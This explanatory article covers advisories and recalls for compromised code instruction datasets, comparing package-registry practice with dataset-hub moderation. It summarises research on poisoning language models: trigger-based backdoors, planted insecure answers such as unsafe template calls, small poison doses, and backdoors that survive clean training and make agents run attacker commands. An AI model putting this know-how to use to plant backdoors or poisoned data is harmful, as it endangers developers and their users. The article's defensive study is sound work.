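# Security advisories and recalls for compromised training datasets

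## Code instruction datasets and the harm a compromised one can do

An advisory is a public record that names a problem in a product, the versions it affects and what users should do about it. In a recall, somebody also withdraws the faulty item and tells the people who already have it what to do. Software developers have used both for years when a package (a reusable piece of code that other programs build on) turns out to be dangerous. Public datasets for training AI models can be dangerous too, but the routines for dealing with them are much less developed. The main case here is the code instruction dataset, a set of programming requests paired with answers, which developers use to train a language model to write code on request.

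A row in a code instruction dataset is usually short. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a 2026 paper on removing backdoors, describes one public example from Cybernative.ai. Each row holds a programming language, a type of security flaw, a question asking for a small piece of code, and two answers, one with secure code and one with deliberately insecure code. Some rows come from people and some from other language models. In *Secure-Instruct* (2025), one version of the pipeline prompts a model for code with a particular flaw, confirms the flaw with a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it), asks for a repair and then checks the repaired version. Insecure code can therefore have a legitimate place in making a good dataset, which makes it harder to tell at a glance that a given insecure row doesn't belong.

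### How one dataset gets into many models

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. For each row, the training program feeds in the request, checks how much probability the model assigns to each successive token of the dataset's answer, and adjusts the model's weights so that this answer becomes more probable. In the usual form, training pushes down the quantity

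$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the request, *y_t* is the token at position *t* in the answer, *y_{<t}* stands for the tokens before it and *θ* for the weights. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is safe. If the answer contains a security hole, training makes the hole more probable.

Most people who fine-tune a model get their training data from a dataset hub, a website where anyone can download datasets and models. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts more than 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets. It keeps them in version-controlled folders, so each saved version of a dataset, called a revision, has its own identifier (a commit hash) and stays in the history after a newer one replaces it. A developer can load a dataset with one line of code and gets the current revision unless that line specifies another. Models on the hub have a description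 page, the model card, which may or may not name the data used to train them.

Popular datasets therefore spread fast and leave incomplete records of where they were used. Developers also concentrate on a few of them. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) cites earlier research which found that the vast majority of practitioners prefer datasets from a handful of elite institutions. Other people merge or rewrite the popular datasets into new ones, and build new models from those already trained on them. A fault in one dataset can therefore reach a model several steps away, whose maker has never heard of that dataset.

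### How a dataset becomes compromised

A compromised dataset contains planted, altered or accidentally corrupted rows that may make a model trained on it misbehave. The cause matters for a recall because it determines which revisions are bad and whether anyone can trust the publisher's help.

The original uploader may have planted the poisoned rows. An attacker can change some answers in a well-known dataset and publish the result as a new or improved version, with full control over the poison. But as Wang and colleagues point out, developers are unlikely to use a dataset from a source they don't trust. An honest uploader can also publish poison unknowingly, by collecting code from public repositories whose popularity an attacker has inflated with fake accounts. In both cases the dataset has been poisoned since its first revision, so there is no clean version to go back to.

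An attacker may instead alter rows in a dataset that people already trust, for example by taking over the maintainer's account or getting a harmful change accepted as a correction. The early revisions are then clean, and people who downloaded the dataset at different times hold different data under the same name. Something similar can happen to data that isn't hosted in one place. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored AI, mentions a tactic that relies on the parts of very large datasets being scattered and sometimes short-lived.

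A dataset can also be compromised by mistake, as when a script shifts the answers by one row or reads the insecure column of a dataset like Cybernative's as the correct one. The resulting model may still do harm, and not only through the code it writes. In the experiments of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions outside programming. After 10,000 rows of corrective training, one such GPT-4o model looked almost clean on the standard test, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions when its instructions resembled a coding session.

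### Why planted code passes for ordinary data

The most troublesome thing planted rows can do is install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the request contains a particular word or pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Planted rows can also tie a bad answer to a kind of task instead of a trigger, so that anyone who asks for that task gets the bad answer.

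*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web programming. A developer wants a function that fills in a web page from a template. The safe answer calls the framework's own function, which neutralises hostile input. The planted answer calls a lower-level function that does the same job without that protection, leaving the site open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. Both answers are valid code and produce the page. A reviewer has to know the framework to see anything wrong, and many honest programmers have written the unsafe version.

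That last point defeats automatic checks. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) left the requests in a small Python dataset unchanged and swapped some of the safe answers for insecure equivalents. The static analyser Semgrep caught 35 of the 60 poisoned rows in a training set of about 1,200, but also flagged 80 clean rows. On a fully clean version it raised 91 false alarms. Two other methods, which look for odd patterns in a model's internal representations of the rows, did worse. Improta still recommends static analysis as a first filter, which seems right, but it cannot certify a dataset when most of its alarms are false.

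Hugging Face lists malware scanning among its security features, but this scanning is meant to catch files that attack the computer that opens them. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't run the code in an instruction dataset, and a row of text that recommends an unsafe function call contains no malware. The harm comes later, when a model trained on the dataset reproduces the pattern in someone's program.

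### How little poison is enough

Researchers long measured poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, which suggested that large datasets are safer because they dilute the poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. The team also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure.

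The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same team then repeated the experiment in fine-tuning, which is closer to how an instruction dataset is used. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned rows, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 rows made little difference. However, Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish and broken refusals rather than insecure code, and they did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

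A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive entirely clean later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then turned the resulting models into agents that type commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The attack still worked some of the time at the lowest dose, 1 part in 200,000. That is about half a million tokens, close to the roughly 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents.

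The most direct result on code instruction data concerns hardware. In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and CodeLlama-13B on 1,000 pairs of requests and circuit descriptions, some of which contained hidden malicious logic. When a request included a trigger, Qwen then produced a malicious circuit 94% of the time and CodeLlama 96%. Filtering the dataset before training, with a detector built for this purpose, lowered the rates only to 91% and 94%. The experiment is good evidence that poisoned instruction pairs can install a backdoor and that cleaning the data afterwards is hard, but it does not establish how few poisoned pairs are needed.

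For ordinary software, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used the formatting style of the developer's own code as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the request. Their poisoned version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen code model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in up to 95% of triggered cases, while its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%. But they used nearly 20,000 training samples to teach that one weakness, and in their scenario the attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it. The result is an upper estimate of the harm, and is little guide to what an attacker could do by slipping a few rows into someone else's dataset.

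The evidence that a few poisoned samples can be enough comes from related tasks. Wang and colleagues trained models to summarise code and found that 20 poisoned samples among 300,000 gave the attack a success rate above 80%. Twenty among 454,451 still implanted a backdoor, and a common defence removed none of them. The models were small by current standards. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned rows to 1,000 clean rows of non-code instruction data so that a model would include a chosen year, animal, place or name in its poems. In the attacker's best configuration, 11 of 12 models did so more than 70% of the time. I think the average over all configurations, 38.8%, is the fairer summary.

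Training choices also affect whether the attack works. At one low dose, Wang and colleagues found that it succeeded more than 30% of the time when the model updated its weights after every example, and never with larger batches. Sun and colleagues saw success fall substantially when training also counted the request's tokens, instead of only the answer's as in the formula above. Two developers can therefore fine-tune on the same compromised revision and end up with one backdoored model and one clean one. A list of everyone who used the dataset identifies the models that might be backdoored, but each would have to be checked.

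None of these experiments shows how often this happens in practice. An experimenter who plants rows and then trains on them skips the uncertain part of an attack, which is getting the rows into a dataset that people use and keeping them there until somebody trains on it. Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data in the real world is less well studied than that of poisoning the public web. An attack is still plausible, because organisations often rely on crowdsourced or community-contributed instruction data, which is difficult to vet, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

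### An invented incident

It helps to have one concrete case to work through. The following one is hypothetical, and no real dataset stands behind it.

A respected group publishes a code instruction dataset of 80,000 rows on a hub. The first revision is clean. In the second, someone alters 200 rows to pair requests containing a certain trigger with insecure code. The third revision removes those rows, leaving 79,800. Months later, a researcher comparing the revisions discovers the altered rows. By then people have trained models on all three revisions, and some have copied the second into their own datasets.

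The altered rows make up 0.25% of the second revision, which is probably enough to compromise some models. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) built their test bed for tracing bad code completions on a dataset of almost the same size, with 80,000 clean files and, for most of the attacks they compared, only 20 poisoned ones. Screening would not have been much of a safeguard. If Semgrep performed as it did for Improta, it would flag about 117 of the 200 altered rows along with some 5,600 unaltered ones, and a reviewer would have to read nearly fifty flagged rows to find each altered one.

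Package registries, the websites that distribute software packages, have established ways of handling the equivalent problem, so they are the natural standard for comparison. To recall the invented dataset, the hub first has to stop people from downloading the second revision, which is still in the history even though the current one is clean. Somebody then has to record the problem publicly, under an identifier that others can cite, with the affected revision and some advice. Someone next has to find the affected datasets and models, first by checking the ones that name their source and then, where makers do not say what they trained on, by testing the models. Finally, someone has to reach the owners, who have to repair or replace what they built.

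## How package registries warn users and withdraw releases

When a package release turns out to be dangerous, the registry can stop new people from installing it, but this doesn't protect projects that already have it. A separate chain of databases and programs carries the warning to those projects in five steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A suspicious release | The package's name, the bad versions and the evidence |
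| Identifier | The report | A public record with its own number |
| Affected versions | The report and the registry's list of releases | A list that a program can read |
| Match | That list and a project's record of what it installed | The bad packages in that project |
| Alert | A match | A message to the project's maintainers, sometimes with a proposed update |

### From report to record

Version 4.1.0 of schemavault, a package on PyPI (the main registry for the Python programming language), went through this process in July 2026. Its publisher presented it as a data-checking tool, but it contained hidden parts of a malicious program. OSV's public record, *Malicious code in schemavault (PyPI)* (2026), credits the report to the researcher Kamil Mańkowski, who named versions 4.1.0 and 4.1.1.

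Mańkowski's report went into a database of malicious packages run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) about an hour after the report's timestamp. Anyone can submit a report there, and the database also automatically imports findings from organisations whose scanners raise few false alarms. Six days later, Amazon's scanner flagged the same two versions, and the database added those findings to the existing record.

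The record's identifier is MAL-2026-6753, where MAL marks a malicious package. A flaw in a package that isn't malicious normally gets a CVE ID, under the CVE Program's rules, or an identifier beginning with GHSA from the advisory database of GitHub, a code-hosting site. Many flaws have both. The sample record in OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* concerns Buildah, a tool for packaging software, and lists CVE-2022-27651 as an alias of GHSA-c3g4-w6cv-6v7h. Programs that read both databases can use the alias to match entries for the same flaw.

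### Why malicious packages have a database of their own

GitHub began publishing separate malware records because registries usually take malware down, and malware doesn't qualify for the usual process for assigning a CVE ID (GitHub, 2022). Without a separate record, developers who had installed a malicious package would have no way to find out that it was malicious once its page was gone.

Users also need different advice for vulnerabilities and malicious packages. A vulnerability is typically a mistake in software people want to keep using, so its record directs them to a fixed version. A package built to steal passwords has no fixed version, so users need to remove it. Partly for this reason, OpenSSF's database excludes vulnerabilities, but it uses the same format as the vulnerability databases. Existing tools can therefore read its records, as Douglas (2026) points out in *Detecting Malicious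 Packages using the OSV API*.

Speed also matters more for malware. GitHub's staff check the package name, version range and severity in an ordinary advisory before it can trigger alerts, but malware advisories can trigger alerts before staff read them. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, a malware report is nearly a yes-or-no question, and a review queue of several days would help the attacker.

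A false or malicious report could lead thousands of projects to avoid a harmless package. GitHub has three protections against this. If an import contains more advisories than a set limit, the whole import stops and staff are alerted. Each advisory links to the exact change in OpenSSF's database that it came from, and staff can undo a batch at once. These protections would limit a flood of bad records, but a single false report could still be published and do some damage before anyone withdrew it.

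OpenSSF corrects a false report by moving it to a folder of withdrawn records and adding the time of withdrawal. OSV.dev, the public service that combines records from many databases, then drops the report from search results. According to OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the report's page stays up, clearly labeled as withdrawn, so that anyone who acted on the warning can see what happened to it.

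### Listing the affected versions

A record has to identify the affected versions precisely enough for a program to act on it. Older vulnerability records often describe software by vendor and product, which programs struggle to match to packages. The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, announced in 2021, uses the registries' own package names and version numbers instead. By May 2023 it was used in 18 ecosystems (registries with their packages and tools) and about 44,000 advisories, according to *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* (Chang and Catlin, 2023).

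The current specification, *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026), requires a record to have only an identifier, the date it was last changed and the version of the format it follows. A useful record also gives the ecosystem, name and versions of each affected package. The ecosystem is necessary because PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry, each have a different package named zlib.

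For schemavault, the list contains just 4.1.0 and 4.1.1. A flaw that runs through dozens of releases is easier to give as a range. In the simplest case, version *v* is affected if

$$v \in V \quad \text{or} \quad a_i \le v < b_i \ \text{ for some } i$$

where *V* is the set of versions listed one by one, *a_i* is a version that introduced the problem and *b_i* is the next version that fixed it. The Buildah record has one range, from 0 to 1.25.0, so it covers every release before 1.25.0.

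A range can also run between two commit hashes. Hashes have no numerical order, so "earlier" means "an ancestor in the project's history", and a program needs a copy of that history to tell which commits are earlier. Chang and Cox (2023) therefore asked for a full list of affected versions alongside such a range in an earlier edition of the format.

The format also handles copies. When a Linux distribution repackages a flawed library, it can publish its own record and name the original record in a field called "upstream". A program can follow these links through several layers of copying. But somebody has to notice that the copy contains the flaw and write the second record.

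### Matching the record to a project

A project usually specifies a range of acceptable versions for each dependency (a package it uses), and the installer chooses one. A lockfile records the exact versions chosen. A program can check a package version for known problems by sending its name, ecosystem and version number to OSV.dev, which returns every matching record. OSV-Scanner, the service's own tool, does this for a whole lockfile. Developers can also set it to run on every proposed change to a project, and the check fails if the change would add a known malicious package.

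GitHub's tool, Dependabot, automatically compares its list of each project's dependencies with the advisory database whenever a new vulnerability is added or the dependencies change. GitHub's *About Dependabot alerts* says that each alert includes a link to the affected file, the severity and a fixed version if there is one. By default, the people who can change the project's code receive the alert.

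Dependabot can also propose an update, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. Since July 2026 it has held back routine updates until a release is at least three days old, to give researchers time to spot malicious releases. It still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub.

Malware alerts are newer, and maintainers have to turn them on. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced them in March for npm only. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) reports that they were extended to PyPI and other registries on 28 July, when GitHub began importing OpenSSF's records. A project that installed schemavault at the start of July would therefore have had no malware alert from Dependabot for several weeks, although the record was public and OSV-Scanner could read it. Once someone turns the alerts on, Dependabot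 also checks the project against older records.

### How long an alert takes

For ordinary vulnerabilities, GitHub's review is the slow step, and Dependabot sends an alert only after it. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, counted 288,604 advisories from 2019 to August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or 8.2%. This share overstates the backlog, because the unreviewed advisories also include some about software outside the registries that GitHub covers and some that don't describe a real vulnerability.

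Some of the advisories that GitHub reviews start with the package's maintainers, who can draft an advisory privately on the site, prepare a fix and publish the two together. Many others appear first in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. For reviewed advisories published after June 2022, the median time from the release of a fix to GitHub's review was 2 days for those that came from maintainers and 28 days for those that came from the catalogue. Before the review, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw, while many users don't know they need it.

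Segal and colleagues also fitted a simple queueing model. The average time from fix to review is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu_1 - \lambda} + \frac{p}{\mu_2}$$

where *λ* is the number of advisories arriving per day, *μ₁* the number that reviewers can handle per day, *p* the share that appears first in the government catalogue and *1/μ₂* the average delay this adds. With the fitted values, the first term comes to about 50 days and the second to 79, for a total of 129. These averages are far above the medians because a few advisories wait for years. If the share going through the catalogue first fell from 47% to 10%, the average would drop to 67 days. The model suggests that getting reports from the people who maintain the package would help a great deal, even with no more reviewers.

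The workload has since grown. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,774 reviewed advisories as of 23 September 2026. Of these, 10,492 had appeared that year, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three years before. Reviews don't seem to have slowed. The average time from publication to review was about 35 days for advisories published between July 2022 and August 2025, and about 19 days for a more recent group. The recent figure understates the delay because it leaves out advisories still awaiting review.

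### Four ways to withdraw a release

Meanwhile, the registry has to decide what to do with the release itself. Its options differ mainly in how they affect projects that have pinned the bad version, meaning that they require exactly that version.

| Method | What it covers | New installation | Installation pinned to that version | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation notice | A release or a whole package | Works, usually with a warning | Works, usually with a warning | Yes |
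| Yank | A release | Skips it | Usually works, with a warning | Yes |
| Quarantine | A whole project | Fails | Fails | Yes, by an administrator |
| Deletion | A release or a whole project | Fails | Fails | Practically never |

A deprecation notice discourages people from using a package but leaves it available. npm still installs a deprecated release if no other release meets the version requirement, and prints a warning.

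Yanking is a compromise between leaving a broken release up and deleting it. In *PEP 592*, the design document that brought yanking to Python, Stufft (2019) noted that deletion breaks the projects of careful developers, who follow good practice by pinning a version. Under Stufft's rules, a person who newly requests a yanked release should get an error, as if it no longer existed. A computer repeating an instruction from before the yank should still get the file, with a warning. The owner can give a reason in free text and can reverse the yank later.

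This suits honest mistakes, such as a release that doesn't work on the Python versions it is supposed to support. It is a poor response to malware, because projects pinned to the malicious release would keep installing it.

The best evidence on how people use yanks comes from Rust, another programming language. *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (Li, Cogo and Bezemer, 2022) examined all 48,823 packages in the registry in October 2020. Owners had yanked 3.7% of releases. They gave a reason, in change logs or on GitHub, for only 5.3% of the packages with a yanked release. The most common reason was an incompatible change in what should have been a minor update, followed by defects. Users therefore can't tell from a yank alone whether a release was dangerous or just inconvenient.

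Yanks also broke some other releases. Cargo, Rust's installer, is stricter than Stufft's rules and won't install a yanked release, even when a project asks for exactly that version, unless an existing lockfile names it. This left 4,158 releases, or 1.4% of the registry, with dependencies that Cargo could no longer satisfy. One package, ring, accounted for 1,631 of them, after its owner yanked old, unsupported versions with no known vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues also found that 46% of packages had accepted at least one yanked release as a dependency. That figure overstates the exposure, since the same packages often accepted a newer release too.

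Quarantine blocks a whole project while an administrator investigates. Before it existed, PyPI's administrators dealt with malware mainly by removing the project and often banning its name. That is nearly impossible to undo, and PyPI had only one full-time security employee to make such decisions. With quarantine, an administrator can block a project from a phone at the weekend and examine it later. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* reports that in the first months administrators quarantined about 140 projects and removed all but one, which they cleared after its owner corrected a breach of the rules.

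PyPI's quarantine applies to a whole project, so if an attacker takes over a respected project and adds a malicious version, quarantine blocks the good versions too. PyPI accepted this because such cases were rare and quarantining single releases would have been more complicated. The invented dataset has the same problem, with one bad revision between two good ones.

### Status markers

At first, PyPI showed a quarantine only on the project's web page, so installers couldn't report why the project's files were missing. *PEP 792* (Woodruff and Tuesca, 2025) proposed that the registry add a status to the information it already sends to installers, and PyPI began doing so in August 2025.

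The standard defines four project statuses. An active project has no restrictions. An archived project stays available but accepts no new releases, because its owner doesn't expect to update it. A quarantined project offers no files for download and accepts no uploads. A deprecated project works normally, but its owner considers it obsolete. PyPI supported all of these except deprecated when the status markers launched.

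A project has exactly one status at a time. Woodruff and Tuesca considered allowing several, so that a project could be both archived and quarantined, but decided that the rules for combining them would be too complicated. A registry can add a reason in free text, although PyPI did not send reasons at launch. The registry can still list a quarantined project's version numbers while leaving out its files. An installer can then tell its user that the project is in quarantine instead of failing without explanation, though the standard doesn't require it to.

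### The four conditions

Registry warnings and withdrawals depend on unique package names, fixed versions, declared dependencies and a client program that checks for them. Even for software, none of these conditions holds perfectly, and where one fails, warnings don't reach the right users.

Alerts that identify packages by name are reliable only if each name refers to one package. GitHub launched malware alerts in June 2022 but soon had to pause them, as its *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* (2022) reported. Some organisations had private packages with the same names as malicious packages on npm, and Dependabot flagged the harmless private code because it didn't check which registry a project used. The current alerts have a narrower version of this problem. GitHub's *Dependabot malware alerts* warns of false alarms when an internal package matches a malicious one in ecosystem,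 name and version.

A list of affected versions stays accurate only if each version always refers to the same files. PyPI comes close to guaranteeing this for Python packages because it doesn't let anyone reuse a file name. The schemavault record goes further by including a cryptographic hash, in effect a fingerprint, of the file for version 4.1.1. Programs also have to order versions the same way. Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* that some tools count a test release such as 1.4.0-alpha.1 as part of an affected range and others ignore it, so two tools can give different results for the same advisory. Commit hashes identify files exactly, but projects that use them may not receive alerts. For GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps in automated workflows, Dependabot sends alerts only to projects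 that use version numbers.

To receive automated alerts, a project has to declare its dependencies in a file that a program can read. If a developer pastes a library's code into a project by hand, the alerting tool has no declared dependency to match against an advisory. Dependabot can also miss declared dependencies, because it reads only a project's main branch and skips archived projects.

Finally, a client program has to check for warnings, because people mostly don't. In *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2024) studied deprecated packages when Python had no standard way to mark them. Nearly all the notices they found were on a package's homepage. They sent a survey to the developers of 2,000 packages that depended on a package whose deprecation had been announced at least six months earlier. Of the 106 who gave valid answers,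 two-thirds didn't know about the deprecation and more than two-thirds rarely or never checked whether their dependencies still had maintainers, but 89.5% wanted to be notified.

The sample is small, and users might hear about a dangerous package sooner than a deprecated one, which is usually just neglected. But package owners can't be relied on to tell users either. In a parallel survey of 118 developers of inactive packages, 75.4% had no plans to announce a deprecation. The users' favourite channels were a warning during installation and an email, both of which software can send without waiting for anyone to visit a homepage.

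## What a dataset hub does when a dataset is reported

Hugging Face posts warnings about a dataset mainly on the dataset's own page, where a developer who downloaded it months ago has little reason to look. The hub can also take the dataset offline, and it scans every uploaded file. Neither measure affects copies that people already have, and the scans don't check what a model would learn from the data. The hub has more than 18 million users, according to Fortune (2026).

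### Making a report

A user reports a dataset by opening a menu on its page, choosing a reason and writing a description. The reasons listed in Hugging Face's *Moderation* are an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" and "other", so a report of poisoned rows would probably go under "other". Sending the form opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the hub's moderation team for review.

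Reports can be quite informal. In *Report*, a staff member, julien-c, reported a dataset behind an access form because it seemed to be empty, then tagged another user directly in case that helped.

The public format is deliberate. Hugging Face said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it wanted users and authors to resolve conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". This works well for an honest mistake, such as a script that shifts the answers by one row, because the maintainer will want to know about it and anyone who reads the discussion can avoid the dataset until it is fixed.

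Public reporting works badly for sabotage. An uploader who planted malicious rows can read the report as soon as it appears and start covering their tracks. A report that names the trigger also shows every reader how to exploit models already trained on the data, before their owners have heard about the problem. Hugging Face's closest equivalent to GitHub's private draft advisories is an email to its security address, which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after an intrusion in July, gave as the contact for any security concern. An email keeps the trigger secret, but other users get no warning until the company acts.

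### What the hub can do about it

Hugging Face's response depends on its content policy, which is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms, recorded no change to the policy between its first capture in May 2026 and its latest in October (*Hugging Face Content Policy*).

A compromised dataset doesn't obviously break the hub's rules. The relevant clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as malware, trojans and viruses. Rows planted to open security holes arguably fall under the first ban. Neither ban covers rows that a script corrupted by accident, although the resulting model may be just as dangerous. The hub couldn't simply ban insecure code in datasets, because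 that would also catch legitimate ones such as Cybernative's.

If staff decide to act, they have several options under the policy, which ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* reproduces in the relevant passage. The mildest is to ask the owner to cooperate or change the content. In the invented incident, such a request might have led to the third revision, but the second would have remained in the history.

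Staff can also "unrank" a dataset. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) confirmed that this option was still in the text in October. An older Hugging Face guide describes a similar step that makes models less visible in the trending tab and in feeds. Fewer newcomers would then find the dataset, but a script that loads it by name would still work.

Another option is the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a pop-up before they see the page. This is the option most like a warning label, though the hub uses it for sensitive content. Ordinary users can also propose the tag, but the owner has to accept the change.

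The strongest step a hub can take is to remove a dataset or disable access to it. As with PyPI's quarantine, this would block the invented dataset's two clean revisions along with the bad one. The maintainer could instead rewrite the history to leave out the bad second revision. But in Git, the version-control system behind the hub, a commit's hash depends on the commits before it. The clean third revision would therefore get a new hash, and projects pinned to the old hash could stop working.

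Finally, staff can restrict a user's interactions or suspend the account. If an attacker has taken over a maintainer's account, suspension stops the attacker but also locks out the person best placed to identify the altered rows. The maintainer can complain by email, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no notice period for suspensions and no deadline for resolving complaints.

The list is open-ended, so staff could take other steps. None of the listed ones involves contacting people who have already downloaded the dataset.

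### What people and programs see afterwards

When a hub disables a dataset, it leaves up a notice that can be useful. Hugging Face's *Access to this dataset has been disabled* replaced the page of an original dataset from LAION, a group that publishes large collections for training image models. In the notice, Hugging Face explains that the dataset is out of date and has legal problems, and links to three corrected versions. Other notices give less detail. Hugging Face disabled one dataset for "not removing gating mechanism after multiple requests". The notice on another consists of one line about publishing private information and a link to the code of conduct.

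Users have sometimes had to work out for themselves why a dataset became unavailable. In one case, kamransoomro84 asked in *Access disabled* whether anybody knew the reason. Another user replied with a link to a LAION maintenance notice and wrote, "I think it's because of this".

Scripts get less information than people do. The hub's Python library, copied in Zitnik Lab's *Source code for huggingface_hub.errors*, contains the error messages. A script that requests a disabled dataset gets error 403 and a message that access to the resource is disabled. A request for a missing repository produces "Repository Not Found" and advice to check the name and the login, while a missing revision produces a separate error. The library adds any message from the server to the error text, so the hub could explain there why it had disabled a dataset, but the library's example of the error includes no reason.

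Deletion is the most confusing case. In *Error*, a post on a DeepLearning.AI forum, the loading program reported that a dataset "doesn't exist on the Hub". The reply suggested checking the dataset's name, whether it was public, and the access token. This is sensible advice for most people who see the message, but a developer whose dataset had just been deleted because it was poisoned would see the same message and might lose time on these checks before looking for another copy.

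Since December 2025, users have been able to duplicate any dataset on the hub almost instantly (Hugging Face, *Duplicate Datasets*, 2025), so other copies of a reported dataset may well exist. Disabling the original doesn't disable the copies, because each has its own name and page.

A program can check many datasets through the hub's programming interface. A listing from Hugging Face gives each dataset's "disabled" field, either true or false, and the commit hash of its current revision. The field resembles PyPI's status markers, but it has only one status besides normal and applies to the whole dataset.

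Some research repositories keep a clearer record. Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN operates, replaces a withdrawn item with a "tombstone" page that gives the reason. OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning datasets, can mark a single version of a dataset as deactivated. The Python library scikit-learn then warns anyone who loads that version that it has known problems, and points to newer versions. Deactivation is close to a yank, and would suit the invented dataset much better than disabling everything.

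### What the scanners check

Hugging Face scans each file for malware whenever someone commits a change. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each file then gets a badge marking it as fine or infected, and a single infected file puts a warning on the whole repository. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Once the owner removes the infected file, the repository appears safe again, so someone who had already downloaded the file would see no warning when checking the page later.

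Another scan checks files saved in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. A pickle file can run commands as soon as somebody opens it, and people have often shared models this way. A further scan looks for secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, that people have left in their files by accident.

The security companies JFrog, Protect AI and VirusTotal also contribute results. JFrog's scanner checks model files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so when the scanner finds some, it analyses what the code could do. This reduces false alarms. According to Hugging Face, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks files in public repositories for exploits in pickle, Keras (a library for building models) and other formats. Protect AI is stricter than JFrog. It treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the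 apparent purpose, according to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025).

By April 2025, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The details are in a public database called Insights DB. Protect AI describes the database only in terms of models, and its scan figures include no datasets.

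VirusTotal, which combines the results of many malware scanners, covers datasets. Since October 2025, users browsing a file on the hub have been able to see VirusTotal's verdict and open its full report. VirusTotal (2025) named data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the new threats to AI when it announced the feature, but the feature gives a verdict on each file.

None of these checks can recognise a poisoned row, because whether a row is harmful depends on how a developer uses it. An insecure function belongs in Cybernative's column of bad examples, but the same function would be poison in the column of good ones. A backdoor is even harder to detect because it is a pattern across rows. The trigger may be an innocent word and the insecure answer an ordinary mistake, so only their repeated appearance together reveals the attack.

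One of Guardian's newer checks looks for "architectural backdoors," which are extra pathways that an attacker has built into a model's structure and are visible in the file that describes the model. The check doesn't address backdoors learned from poisoned rows, because these are spread through the model's numerical weights and leave its structure normal.

Data can also attack the software that loads it, and in that case the usual advisory process for software works. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) recorded a flaw in `datasets`, the library that most people use to load data from the hub. An attacker could put a file name in a dataset's metadata that made the library read private files from the user's computer. If the user then saved or republished the dataset, those files were included in it. The flaw got a CVE ID because it was in the library, and a developer can fix it by updating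 the library.

### Pinning a dataset to one revision

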